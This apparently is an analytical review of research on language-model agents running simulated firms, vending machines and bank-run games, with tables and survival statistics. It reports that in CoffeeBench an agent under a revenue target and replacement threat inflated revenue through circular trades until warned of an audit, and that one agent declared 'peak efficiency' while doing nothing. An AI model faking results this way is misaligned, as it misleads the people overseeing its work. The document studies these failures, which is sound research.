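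The researchers propose a simple test that they did not run. It would add a reminder to the prompt that owners can raise wages when a shift sells out, and change nothing else. If wages then rose with revenue, the owners had overlooked an option. If wages stayed flat, the likelier causes would be the owners' incentives or the models' reluctance to change a routine. The researchers have released the data from all their runs, including the seven they set aside, so others can check the published figures. They haven't released the program that runs the town, so anyone else testing the reminder would have to rebuild Lakeside first.

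## Simulated firms: bankruptcy with and without competitors

The businesses in Lakeside rarely changed prices, and every accepted run reached its planned end. Other researchers put one agent in charge of a single firm and end the run if the firm can't pay its bills. In the simplest version, the firm has no rivals and shares no resources, so conflict between agents can't explain its failure.

### One vending machine

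Backlund and Petersson (2025) built an early test of this kind, *Vending-Bench*, at their company, Andon Labs. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks up products, orders them from wholesalers by email and sets prices. A helper agent does the physical work, such as restocking the machine and collecting the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and goods arrive a few days after an order. Once a day, the simulation calculates sales from the prices, selection, weekday, season and weather.

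The firm is bankrupt if it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Otherwise the run stops after 2,000 messages, however many simulated days they cover. The score is the firm's net worth, which is its cash, including money still in the machine, plus unsold goods at the price the agent paid. Each model had five runs. The human result comes from one person who played for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Share of the run until then |
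|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |

These models are long out of date, but their results still show how much runs of the same model can differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average net worth, yet it increased its net worth in only three of five runs. Those three must have averaged at least $3,360, while the other two ended at or below the starting $500. The weaker o3-mini made a profit in four of five runs. Much of the profit was in unsold goods, and only one of the two models' ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash. Sonnet's most valuable firm kept ordering new goods while older ones sat in storage.

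Few of these firms can have failed for lack of money alone. At $2 a day, $500 lasts 250 days, and the bankruptcy rule allows another ten. The longest run, by o3-mini, covered 222 days. An agent that bought and sold nothing would have outlasted every run, so only one that spent its cash on goods and didn't sell them could go bankrupt. Usually, the agent stopped doing business. Every model, on average, stopped selling before its run ended, while the daily fee slowly reduced what was left.

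### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It began to go wrong when the agent assumed that its goods had arrived while they were still on the way, so its attempts to restock the machine produced errors. The agent also misremembered the rules, believing that the firm would fail after ten days without a sale, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It therefore mistook a short delay, which would have cost $2 a day, for a fatal one.

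The agent searched the web for a support team that didn't exist, emailed an "Executive Team" about an imminent collapse and announced that it was closing the business. When the program kept charging the daily fee, the agent tried to contact the FBI. The firm had enough money to continue throughout. No Sonnet run ended with a net worth below $476, so this one lost at most $24 of its starting value.

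Backlund and Petersson attribute such failures to a loss of coherence over long runs, meaning that the agent's actions no longer fit the facts it has received or the plan it was following. Other failures were less dramatic. Some agents forgot about orders they had placed, and o3-mini spent long periods doing little more than waiting for the next day.

Sonnet made the original mistake in its run, but the simulation's rules partly explain why the episode escalated for as long as it did. The environment had no command for closing a business, and whenever the model replied without using a tool, a message reminded it to continue. A person who mistakenly thought the business had closed could have gone home, but the agent had to keep producing text about a situation it had misunderstood.

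### A full year in business

The second version of the test uses longer runs, so an agent that sells nothing now goes bankrupt before the run ends. Each run lasts a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that tracks the public leaderboard. The daily fee totals $730 over that year, and agents still start with only $500. The new version also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondary summary, agents also pay $100 per million tokens they write, so long deliberation can drain the firm's money much as it drained energy accounts in the Energy Society.

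The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of this. The $63,000 is a calculation of how much the market allows a player to earn. No one has achieved it, so it doesn't show how well people would actually do.

*AutoVend* (2026) describes a multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several competing agents run one machine each. According to a slide from a talk by Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026), both versions take about 2,000 turns per run, while the other tests listed take 175 or fewer. Newer tests put agents in charge of a supermarket, an online shop or up to four online stores that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* points out that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards, so one early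 mistake can do damage for weeks.

*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an open version of the vending business, with a larger range of goods, and two other jobs. In one, a freelancer chooses tasks, solves them for pay and has to rest. In the other, the operator of a content platform tries to keep its users, who drift away if the operator does nothing. All three jobs last up to 365 days, and the agent can take between one and five actions a day, depending on the job.

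The vending business fails if it has no cash and has gone too long without a sale. The freelancer fails if money or energy falls to zero or stress reaches 100, and the platform fails if it has too few users left. The table shows six of the nine models in the results, with five runs each for vending and three for the other jobs.

| Model | Vending (net worth) | Freelance (income) | Platform (average daily users) |
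|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,272 | 2,697 | 1,396 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,676 | 1,816 | 1,194 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2,125 | 286 | 1,210 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,844 | 242 | 1,595 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 | 1,434 | 1,096 |
| GLM-5 | 933 | 1,022 | 1,272 |

Some of the freelancers probably went broke. DeepSeek's three runs had an average of 286 and a standard deviation of 494, which fits one run that earned about 860 and two that earned almost nothing. Claude's figures suggest the same pattern. Hu and colleagues draw shorter lines on their plot for agents that failed before the end of the year, but their table doesn't give the number of failures.

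Comparing the two best models in each job revealed two main weaknesses. The first was a poor choice of priorities. The platform's hidden rules rewarded quantity, so Claude led with 643 items of moderate quality, while Gemini 3 Pro produced 326 better ones. The second was wasted actions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash waited instead of looking for new products, or repeatedly requested the same list of tasks. Three human experts averaged 1,404 daily users on the platform, fewer than Claude, so the models' weaknesses there weren't unique to them.

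Earnings in the vending job also depend on whether an agent discovers an odd feature of the market. Demand for a group of products is

$$D = D_0\left(\frac{P}{P_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $D_0$ is demand at the reference price $P_{\text{ref}}$, which equals the wholesale price. For staples such as bread, the exponent $\eta$ is -1. Suppose bread costs $1 wholesale and customers buy 12 loaves a day at that price. At $2 they buy six, for a profit of $6, but at $12 they still buy one, for a profit of $11. Under this formula, the best price for bread is therefore absurdly high. Real customers would go elsewhere, so a large profit in this market doesn't necessarily show that a model would run a shop well.

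### Six firms in a coffee market

A lone vending agent deals with suppliers and customers that are part of the environment. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), published in June and since revised, simulates firms that trade with one another. Over 90 days, two farmers grow coffee, two roasters buy and roast it, and two retailers sell it to simulated consumers. The model under test runs one of the roasters. In the main runs of the revised version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

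Each firm starts with $7,000 and some coffee, and pays $25 to $50 a day in fixed costs. It can take up to 20 actions a day, such as posting an offer, sending a message or roasting beans. Buyers normally have 30 days to pay, roasted coffee spoils after 21 days, and shipments may be late or lost. One farmer charges less but delivers only 60 percent of the agreed amount in almost a third of its shipments, which the agents have to discover themselves. Bad weather also cuts the farms' output to 40 percent for one week.

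A firm is bankrupt if its cash is below zero when its turn begins, or if it can't pay an invoice that is more than 30 days overdue. Its creditors then write off what it owes them, so one bankruptcy could lead to another.

The score is net income, which is revenue minus cost of goods sold, running costs and interest. The table shows averages over three runs. The effort setting controls how long a model reasons. The last column shows the total income of all six firms in the high-effort runs.

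| Roaster under test | Net income, highest effort | Net income, lowest effort | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $3,705 | $44,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $4,538 | $54,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $453 | $51,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | -$543 | $38,600 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $5,559 | $35,100 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $2,381 | $33,400 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $2,119 | $43,200 |
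| Gemini 3.8 Flash | -$210 | $4,164 | $29,500 |
| Fixed rule, no language model | $3,163 | | $34,800 |
| Does nothing | -$2,806 | | $14,600 |

On average, the fixed rule earned more than three of the eight models, though its results varied widely. More reasoning raised Sonnet's income fourfold, but Gemini did better with less reasoning. Opus averaged $12,194 instead of $5,577 when different software connected it to the market, so a low score isn't always due to the model.

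Sugiura and colleagues attribute much of Sonnet's lead to hard bargaining with the farmers. The two farms together earned $3,100 when Sonnet ran the roaster and between $5,000 and $13,000 when other models did. The six firms together earned more when GPT-6 Astra ran it. A firm's income therefore reflects both how well it runs its business and how much it can take from its neighbours. In 30-day runs where a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash, ran the other five firms, Sonnet earned $7,920 instead of $4,324.

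The roaster that did nothing harmed other firms the most. Over 90 days, one of its retailers earned $900 and the other roughly nothing, compared with $9,400 and $7,400 when the fixed rule ran the roaster. The rival roaster, now the only buyer of raw beans and the only supplier of roasted ones, earned $15,700. The supply chain could work badly without any of these firms going bankrupt or being in conflict with the inactive roaster.

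### Forgetting, or losing the thread?

An agent might lose coherence because it no longer has access to the facts it needs. In the first vending test, the agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes and look them up. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the failures and the moment when this window filled up, and they conclude that limited memory wasn't the cause. Their finding rules out a sudden breakdown when the oldest text first disappears. But some text is always missing after that moment, so an agent could still fail much later because it needed a message it hadn't saved.

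Hu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by varying the window from 32 to 1,024 steps on the content platform. Longer windows didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 128 steps and got worse as the window grew beyond that. An agent takes one action a day on the platform, so a window of 1,024 steps should cover the entire year. The model therefore did worse with that window than it did with 128 steps, even though it had probably forgotten nothing.

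Better organized memory was more useful than a longer record. A model may not use a fact just because it appears somewhere in a long text. In a test with the same starting figures as the vending job, Gemini 3 Flash's profit rose from 5,676 to 10,099 with an added store of recent events. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 11,282 to 18,939 when it could retrieve earlier episodes that resembled the current one. These results suggest that memory matters, although they measure profit rather than survival.

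In the first version of CoffeeBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 became inactive for long periods in all three of its runs, starting on days 25, 26 and 66, even though its history was intact. On day 26 of one run, it had $13,225 of its original $15,000 and plenty of coffee to sell. It wrote that the business was "now operating at peak efficiency" and that it would spend the remaining 64 days carrying out its strategy. After that, it did nothing but wait for the next day until the simulation ended.

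Sugiura and colleagues call this *idle drift*. In that run it began when the history reached about 103,000 tokens. The program didn't shorten the history until 160,000 tokens, so no earlier messages were missing. The researchers suggest that the length of the text may have changed the model's behaviour, or that the model was trying to save tokens, but they haven't tested either explanation. They had also switched off or minimized reasoning for all models in that version, which may have contributed.

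Haiku's actions contradicted its plan even though no one had driven it out of the market. Other firms could still send it messages and offers, but it ignored them. The same failure could have happened at a vending machine, unlike the overfishing at the lake. A firm with competitors can also lose coherence, so their presence doesn't prove that they caused its failure.

### Sales that exist only on paper

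When a simulation has more than one firm, two of them can also help each other falsify their results. In a circular trade, one firm sells goods to another at an inflated price and then buys them back. Suppose one roaster makes 20 kilograms of coffee for $6 a kilogram, sells it to the other roaster for $100 a kilogram, and buys it back at the same price. Each firm records $2,000 in revenue, although the coffee and the money are back where they started.

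The effect on profit is mostly temporary. The first roaster records a gain of $1,880, but it now carries the same coffee in its accounts at $2,000. When it sells the coffee to a retailer for $13 a kilogram, it records a loss of $1,740. The remaining $140 is what it would have earned without the circular trade, but the revenue from that trade stays in the accounts.

In the first version of CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues told the roaster that its board demanded $50,000 in revenue, that nothing else counted, and that it would be replaced if it missed the target. They saw no circular trades and suggested that frontier models might still lack the ability to plan them.

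The revised version overturns that result. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters for 30 days under a revenue target, the roasters made circular trades at inflated prices in all three runs. The researchers then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, which either warned that an auditor would review all transactions or stated that such trades are fraud and not allowed.

| Instruction | Runs with inflated circular trades | Revenue | Net income |
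|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| Revenue target and audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | -$2,065 |
| Revenue target and prohibition | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | -$3,896 |

Either sentence alone stopped the inflated trades, though each was tested in only three runs. The count includes only trades above a price threshold, so it would miss a scheme at nearly normal prices. The first version differed in more than its models. It used little or no reasoning, and a different model ran the rival, so the results don't show which change made the difference. Sugiura and colleagues note that real accounting rules might not recognize this revenue at all.

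The honest runs, which had no circular trades, lost more money because the agents pursued the target by selling real coffee below cost. In the last row, they lost more than half of their starting cash in a month. If cash had kept falling at that rate, the firm would have gone bankrupt in less than eight weeks. So a coherent agent could ruin its firm by following instructions to ignore profit.

### Do current models still go bankrupt?

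Sugiura and colleagues report no bankruptcies among the 2026 models in the revised market, but its rules make bankruptcy unlikely. The roaster that did nothing paid $2,700 in fixed costs over 90 days, wrote off $176 of spoiled coffee and earned about $70 in interest. It finished with more than $4,300 in cash. Even a retailer, which has the highest fixed costs, could do nothing for the entire run and still have about $2,500. Gemini's average loss of $210 at high effort was far too small to threaten bankruptcy.

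Active firms run a greater risk, because they can be profitable and still have no cash when a bill arrives. On day 14 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in its notes that its cash would fall to about $550 by the morning of day 19. Customers owed it more than $3,500, due between days 17 and 20. It decided to pay its own invoices on the day they were due instead of early. This was a sensible response to a real shortage, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had once tried to close a solvent business over a late delivery. Two episodes don't establish a trend, but they are consistent with the much better results of recent models.

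The evidence for earlier models is less reassuring, since some of the EcoGym freelancers of late 2025 and early 2026 seem to have run out of money. For the latest models, Vending-Bench 2 is the harder survival test, because a year of inactivity there ends in bankruptcy. CoffeeBench could become a similar test if each roaster started with $2,000 instead of $7,000, because a roaster that became inactive at the start would then go bankrupt in about 67 days. Running the same model against five firms that follow fixed rules, and then against five language models, would show how many of the failures depend on the presence of other language-model agents.

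## Bank runs and other financial failures among agents

In a bank run, depositors can bring down a sound bank even if each of them reasons correctly.

### How a sound bank can fail

Suppose ten people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank keeps $200 in cash and lends out $800. In a year the borrowers will repay $960, so the bank can pay the $110 it promises each depositor who waits. Depositors may withdraw their $100 today instead, but if the bank has to sell all its loans today, it gets only $600. If it can't pay everyone who asks, it pays them in random order until the money is gone.

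| Other depositors who withdraw | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | $110 | $100 |
| 4 | $107 | $100 |
| 5 | $96 | $100 |
| 7 | $53 | $100 |
| 9 | $0 | $80 on average |

A depositor should wait if they expect at most four others to withdraw, and withdraw if they expect five or more. If all ten depositors expect calm, they all wait and the bank survives, but if they all expect a run, they all withdraw and the bank fails. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this argument about self-fulfilling expectations in 1983. Their model explains why both outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which will occur.

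### Fifteen depositors

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested which outcome language models reach. Their bank has 15 depositors, all played by one model, who hold 15 units in total. The bank holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. Depositors who stay to the end receive 1.114 per unit, and those who withdraw early receive 1. These proportions match those that Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used for Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023.

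The simulation lasts up to 12 rounds, but the depositors don't know this limit. They know the returns and the rules for failure, and see the bank's balance sheet and the share of deposits withdrawn as of the previous round. They can't talk to each other. Each depositor states a probability of withdrawing, which the program uses to decide at random whether they withdraw. The bank pays out at most 3.75 units per round, and requests above that amount lapse.

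The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal, or if its cash and the final value of its assets no longer cover what it will owe the remaining depositors. Once total withdrawals $w$ have used up the cash, the second condition is

$$1.131\left(15.075 - \frac{w - 1.125}{0.85}\right) < 1.114\,(15 - w).$$

The bank fails when the amount withdrawn, $w$, exceeds 8.48. Each further unit withdrawn cancels a debt of 1.114 but forces the bank to sell assets that would have paid 1.33. With equal deposits, the bank survives eight withdrawals but not nine. After nine, the other six depositors get about 0.82 each. A depositor who could decide only once should therefore stay only if she thinks the chance of failure is below about 39 percent.

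The researchers ran seven models five times each, and 27 of the 35 banks failed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept its bank from failing in all five runs, MiniMax M3 in two and Qwen3.8 Flash in one. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash lost every bank.

### Panic or many small doubts?

Asking depositors for a probability of withdrawing, instead of a direct choice, could make banks fail without any panic. If every depositor stated a 10 percent probability in every round, 72 percent would leave over 12 rounds on average, and about nine banks in ten would fail. Even at 5 percent, about one bank in five would fail. An agent that thinks staying is better should answer 0, but a model may answer 10 just to express some doubt. Fu and colleagues suggest a version with direct choices as a further check but report no results from one.

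Results from a stronger and a weaker bank show that small doubts can't be the whole explanation. The researchers tested four of the models with these banks, which had higher or lower returns and different reserves. The middle column below shows the solvency condition applied to each version, assuming everything else stayed the same.

| Version of the bank | Withdrawals that make it insolvent (of 15 units) | Banks that failed (of 20) |
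|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 3.7 | 20 |
| Standard | 8.5 | 19 |
| Stronger | 11.5 | 17 |

If depositors had stated a probability of 10 percent throughout, only about a third of the stronger banks would have failed. They must have stated higher probabilities, and in the standard version the average did rise toward 53 percent, although this average still includes the last answers from banks that had already failed.

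### Nervous lenders and hesitant investors

In the second environment, eight lenders have each lent one unit to a borrower, and their claims grow by 2 percent a round. Two loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A lender whose loan is due can demand repayment or renew the loan for one round. The borrower has 0.2 units of cash. Its assets will pay 9.5 units between rounds 4 and 7, but they fetch only 70 percent of that if it sells them early. The lenders know this schedule and the number of rounds.

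If all eight lenders renew, each receives 1.149 in round 7. However, the published figures imply that any two repayments before round 4 make the borrower insolvent. Two lenders can therefore cause a default in the first round, before the other six can decide whether to renew. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 runs, 26 of them before its first assets paid out.

Fear of the other lender can't justify demanding repayment in round 1, though, because renewing once pays more whatever the other lender does. The borrower survives the round even if the other lender demands repayment, so a lender that renews can collect 1.04 in round 2 instead of 1.02 in round 1. A lender that demanded repayment in round 1 hadn't thought one round ahead. The paper doesn't report how many of the defaults began with such a demand.

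The third environment is a crowdfunding campaign. Fifteen investors have one unit each, and the founder needs 14 units within nine rounds to launch a project that pays 1.15 per unit. Money in the bank earns 3 percent a round, while pledged money earns nothing until the launch. In theory, there are again two possible outcomes: everyone pledges at once, or nobody does. Only 8 of 35 campaigns failed, including all five with Claude Sonnet 5.

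A failed campaign does much less damage than a failed bank, because investors get their pledges back. The researchers measure the total payoff on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A group that never pledges and only collects interest scores about 0.64 by their formula. Sonnet's groups scored 0.63, so they probably pledged very little.

Every model was more prone to failure in some games than in others. DeepSeek never lost a bank but defaulted in all five runs of the loan game, while Sonnet lost every bank but repaid its loans in three of the five. A model's result in one of these games is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle another.

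### Promises the agents can't break

Fu and colleagues then let agents bind themselves in three ways. With *paid commitments*, the bank offers extra money to depositors who promise to stay, and those who accept can't back out. With an *unpaid agreement*, the bank asks for the same promise without paying, and depositors can leave after one round's notice. In a *coalition*, depositors organize themselves, and leaving takes three rounds. The borrower and the founder have similar options. The program enforces every promise, but each agent binds only itself, whereas the laws in Rehm's fishery applied to everyone.

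The table shows how many runs succeeded. Each model has five runs per column.

| | No promises | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank: GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bank: Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Bank: GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bank: Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bank: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
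| Bank: MiniMax M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bank: all models (of 35) | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Loans: all models (of 35) | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Crowdfunding: all models (of 35) | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Depositors saved 18 more banks with coalitions than they had without promises, and four models accounted for 17 of those. Coalitions made almost no difference for the two GPT models. With five runs per model, the results for individual models are uncertain. Terra's coalitions lost all five standard banks but saved three of five weaker ones, which suggests that chance played a large part.

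The coalitions succeeded because they locked in enough deposits to keep the bank from failing. The standard bank fails only if more than 8.48 units leave, so once depositors have locked in more than 6.52 units, it survives even if all the others are frightened and withdraw. Coalition members locked in 6.35 units on average in the first round alone.

Simulations in which agents committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when they committed 10 percent or less. This is one of the paper's main findings, but it is less surprising given that a lasting commitment of about 43 percent guarantees survival in the standard bank. Paid commitments have a disadvantage here because the promised money counts as a debt in the solvency test.

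None of the mechanisms lowered a model's number of successful runs in the standard versions, but some left the group poorer. When the founder could pay for pledges, all five of Sonnet's projects launched, yet the total payoff fell from 0.630 to 0.588, probably because money in the pool earned no interest for several rounds. With the unpaid agreement, no project launched and the payoff fell to 0.475.

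### Did communication calm the depositors?

Fu and colleagues write that communication "trumps compensation", but they didn't test communication by itself. Their mechanisms give agents more information and also lock up money. Letting depositors announce their intentions without committing to them would separate the two effects.

Some evidence suggests that the information helped. In simulations with coalitions, depositors who hadn't joined stated a withdrawal probability of around 20 percent throughout. One Sonnet depositor pointed to 5.604 units of protected deposits and a round without withdrawals, and put its probability of withdrawing at 5 percent. The program certified the deposit and withdrawal figures, so no one could spread a false rumour about them.

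Rajan and Ruaño studied unverified messages by simulating three banks, each with 50 depositors who read their neighbours' posts from the previous round. When two banks shared some customers, trouble at the first brought down the second in 20 percent of simulations if depositors had no links within each bank, and in 65 percent if they did.

These results show that connections can spread withdrawals, but they are weaker evidence about language models, because depositors that followed a simple formula produced much the same pattern. The prompt for the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, also states that depositors are more likely to withdraw when their neighbours are worried, so some of the contagion comes from the instructions.

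Rajan and Ruaño report only one simulation with language models in detail, giving withdrawal rates of 81.3 percent for uninsured depositors and 34.5 percent for insured ones. A higher rate for uninsured depositors is plausible, since insured depositors have little to fear. But none of the three banks lost more than 40 percent of its deposits, even though 93 percent of depositors at one of them were meant to be uninsured. The rates must therefore count something other than completed withdrawals, perhaps requests.

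In GovSim's fishery, removing discussion hardly affected survival. A bank's survival depends more than a fishery's on what its depositors believe about each other, so messages can do more to prevent or cause its failure.

### Good reasoning and different expectations

A fisher who catches an extra tonne gains from it this month even if everyone else holds back, whereas a depositor in the standard bank who leaves while the others stay gives up 0.114 units. Depositors therefore don't have to sacrifice anything to keep the bank open, but they do have to be confident that enough others will stay. When the bank fails, the loss comes from selling good assets too early, even if no depositor took more than her own money.

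To judge whether a depositor reasoned badly, one has to know what it expected the others to do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), examined these expectations in a similar game. Thirty agents, all running on DeepSeek R1, decide once whether to redeem their shares in a fund with 50 investors. The other 20 investors always stay. Redeeming pays 1. If $W$ investors redeem, each one who stays receives

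$$2\theta\,\frac{50 - 1.25W}{50 - W},$$

where $\theta$ measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and above about 0.77, staying is always better. In between, either choice is right if everyone else makes it too.

The agents behaved as the theory predicts at both ends of the scale. A single agent with no other active investors also switched from redeeming to staying at around 0.5, the correct point. In the middle range, however, groups of 30 split. At $\theta = 0.55$, staying is better as long as no more than 13 others redeem. The agents calculated such limits correctly but disagreed about what the others would do, even though they had all received the same prompt. Some stayed because they expected the others to stay. The rest redeemed because they expected redemptions, considered both choices equally likely or guarded against the worst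 case.

Anand and colleagues then gave each agent a slightly different private estimate of $\theta$ instead of the true value. In the runs whose reasoning they analysed, the agents now all expected the others to redeem if their estimates fell below a certain threshold. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a short summary of the study, reports that such signals lead the agents to take the same action. That overstates the result at $\theta = 0.55$, where 16 of 30 redeemed and 14 stayed because the agents shared a rule but their estimates fell on different sides of the threshold.

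Fu and colleagues could run a similar check by asking each depositor how many others it expects to withdraw before asking how likely it is to withdraw itself. Withdrawing is reasonable if the depositor expects a run, even if that forecast is too pessimistic, but it is a mistake if the depositor expects few others to withdraw.

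## What a short run that ends in collapse can show

A survival rate depends on how many runs the researchers made, when they stopped them, and how hard the environment would have been for any player. It doesn't show whether the agents panicked or miscalculated.

### Eight survivals in fifteen runs

In the 2024 GovSim experiments, GPT-4o kept the shared resource alive in eight of fifteen runs, or 53 percent. If every run has the same chance of survival and the runs are independent, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of chances that fit this result:

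$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of runs that survived (8/15), $n$ is the number of runs (15), and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval is about 30 to 75 percent. For Claude-3 Opus, which survived seven runs, it is about 25 to 70 percent, so the two models could easily be equally good.

A few runs without a collapse also don't show that the collapse rate is low. If the true rate is $c$, the chance of seeing no collapse in five runs is $(1-c)^5$. That chance is still 5 percent when $c$ is 45 percent, so five clean runs can't rule out a rate of up to about 45 percent at 95 percent confidence. It would take 29 runs without a collapse to bring that limit below 10 percent. Emergence AI published only one run for each of its first towns, which is even weaker evidence. A single collapse is compatible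 with a true rate as low as 5 percent.

These calculations assume that all runs come from one pool, which isn't true of GovSim. GPT-4o survived in all five lake runs, one of five pasture runs and two of five river runs. The 53 percent is an average over these three stories, and it would have been higher if Piatti and colleagues had done more lake runs. A new seed doesn't change the story, the growth rate or the instructions, and repeat runs were often nearly identical. If all five runs of each story were exact copies, the experiment would contain only three observations.

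To make a claim about shared resources in general, researchers would have to decide which situations they care about and draw a sample of them, with different wordings, growth rates and group sizes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out a similar requirement for using language models in place of people in experiments. A model's accuracy on the tested scenarios carries over only to the larger set from which the researcher sampled them, and only if the scenarios were not in the model's training text.

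That second condition is a problem for GovSim because its rules have been public since 2024. A model trained later may have read that ten tonnes is the safe catch, and its success at the lake would then be weak evidence that it could manage an unfamiliar resource. A researcher who is interested in unfamiliar resources and can do only fifteen runs would learn more about them from fifteen different situations than from three situations run five times each, but would learn less about each situation.

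### What another year would add

The rules make a collapse final, but survival means only that a group had not collapsed by month twelve. Statisticians call a survivor's lifetime *censored* because it is known only to be at least twelve months. If Piatti and colleagues had let GPT-4o's fifteen groups continue for a second year, some of the eight survivors might have failed, but none of the seven failed groups could have recovered, so the survival rate could not have risen. The mean survival time was 9.3 months with survivors counted as 12. It could not have fallen, and it would have reached 15.7 months if all eight had lasted 24.

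The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that the risk of collapse is the same every month. Surviving 24 months then means surviving 12 months twice, so the chance is

$$0.53^2 \approx 0.28.$$

This is a risk of about 5 percent a month, and at that rate half of the groups would be gone in 13 months. Toby Ord applied the same idea to single agents working on tasks of different lengths in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the risk is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord called the evidence for a constant risk only suggestive.

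For GovSim, the 28 percent is probably wrong even if the risk is constant within each story, because the risk differs between stories. If it is constant within each story, one group is as likely to last 24 months as two separate groups in that story are to both last 12. The five runs of each story make ten possible pairs. Both groups survived in all ten lake pairs, one river pair and no pasture pairs, which averages 37 percent. The overall risk would appear to fall in the second year, but only because most of the pasture and river groups would have collapsed, leaving mostly lake groups.

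Zhao (2026) works out the general version of this problem in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. By 2026, Ord had changed his mind and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks with different constant risks can produce the same curve. In one set of simulated data, the risk was constant within every task, yet a standard fit gave 0.53, where 1 means constant risk and lower values mean falling risk.

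Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations, and the pairs of lakes and pastures are a simple use of Zhao's method. The method requires independent runs, but runs that are near-copies of each other succeed or fail together too often, so the 37 percent may be too high. Zhao also applied the method to task data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. One release of the data gave evidence against a falling risk for five frontier models. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

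Researchers who simulate economies can see when each run fails, so they can count how many of the groups still running collapse each month. In GovSim's lake scenario, the risk of collapse for weak models is highest in the first month, when the agents harvest before they have talked.

In the shared electricity reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied, the risk of running out started low and then rose. When energy was scarcest, the reserve first ran out between rounds 14 and 20 on average, depending on the model. If the researchers had stopped after twelve rounds, as GovSim does, they would have recorded few empty reserves, even though most were on their way to running out. Reporting whether the stock is still falling at the end of a run would catch these cases. A short run can also mislead about survivors. In Lakeside, the order of wealth looked almost fixed after two weeks but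 not after twelve.

### Would a simple rule have survived?

A survival rate is hard to interpret without knowing how other players would do under the same rules. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) provides such a comparison for GovSim's fishery. Its players are small programs that read no instructions. Each program keeps a table that scores every combination of eleven stock levels and eight possible catches, from 0 to 50 tonnes. It practises for a million simulated months, raising or lowering the scores according to the rewards it receives, a method called Q-learning. The programs then play the usual twelve months, starting with a full lake.

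The researchers also computed the best policy that all agents could follow together. The table shows the results for five agents, averaged over five seeds.

| Player | Request from a full lake (tonnes each) | Months survived | Catch per agent over the year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed best common policy | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 |
| Rewarded for its own catch | 48.4 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Rewarded for the group's average catch, half of practice choices random | 0.2 | 12.0 | 2 |
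| Rewarded for the group's average catch, a tenth of practice choices random | 9.4 | 12.0 | 113 |
| Kant-Q, shared random choices in practice | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, separate random choices in practice | 26.2 | 5.4 | 50 |

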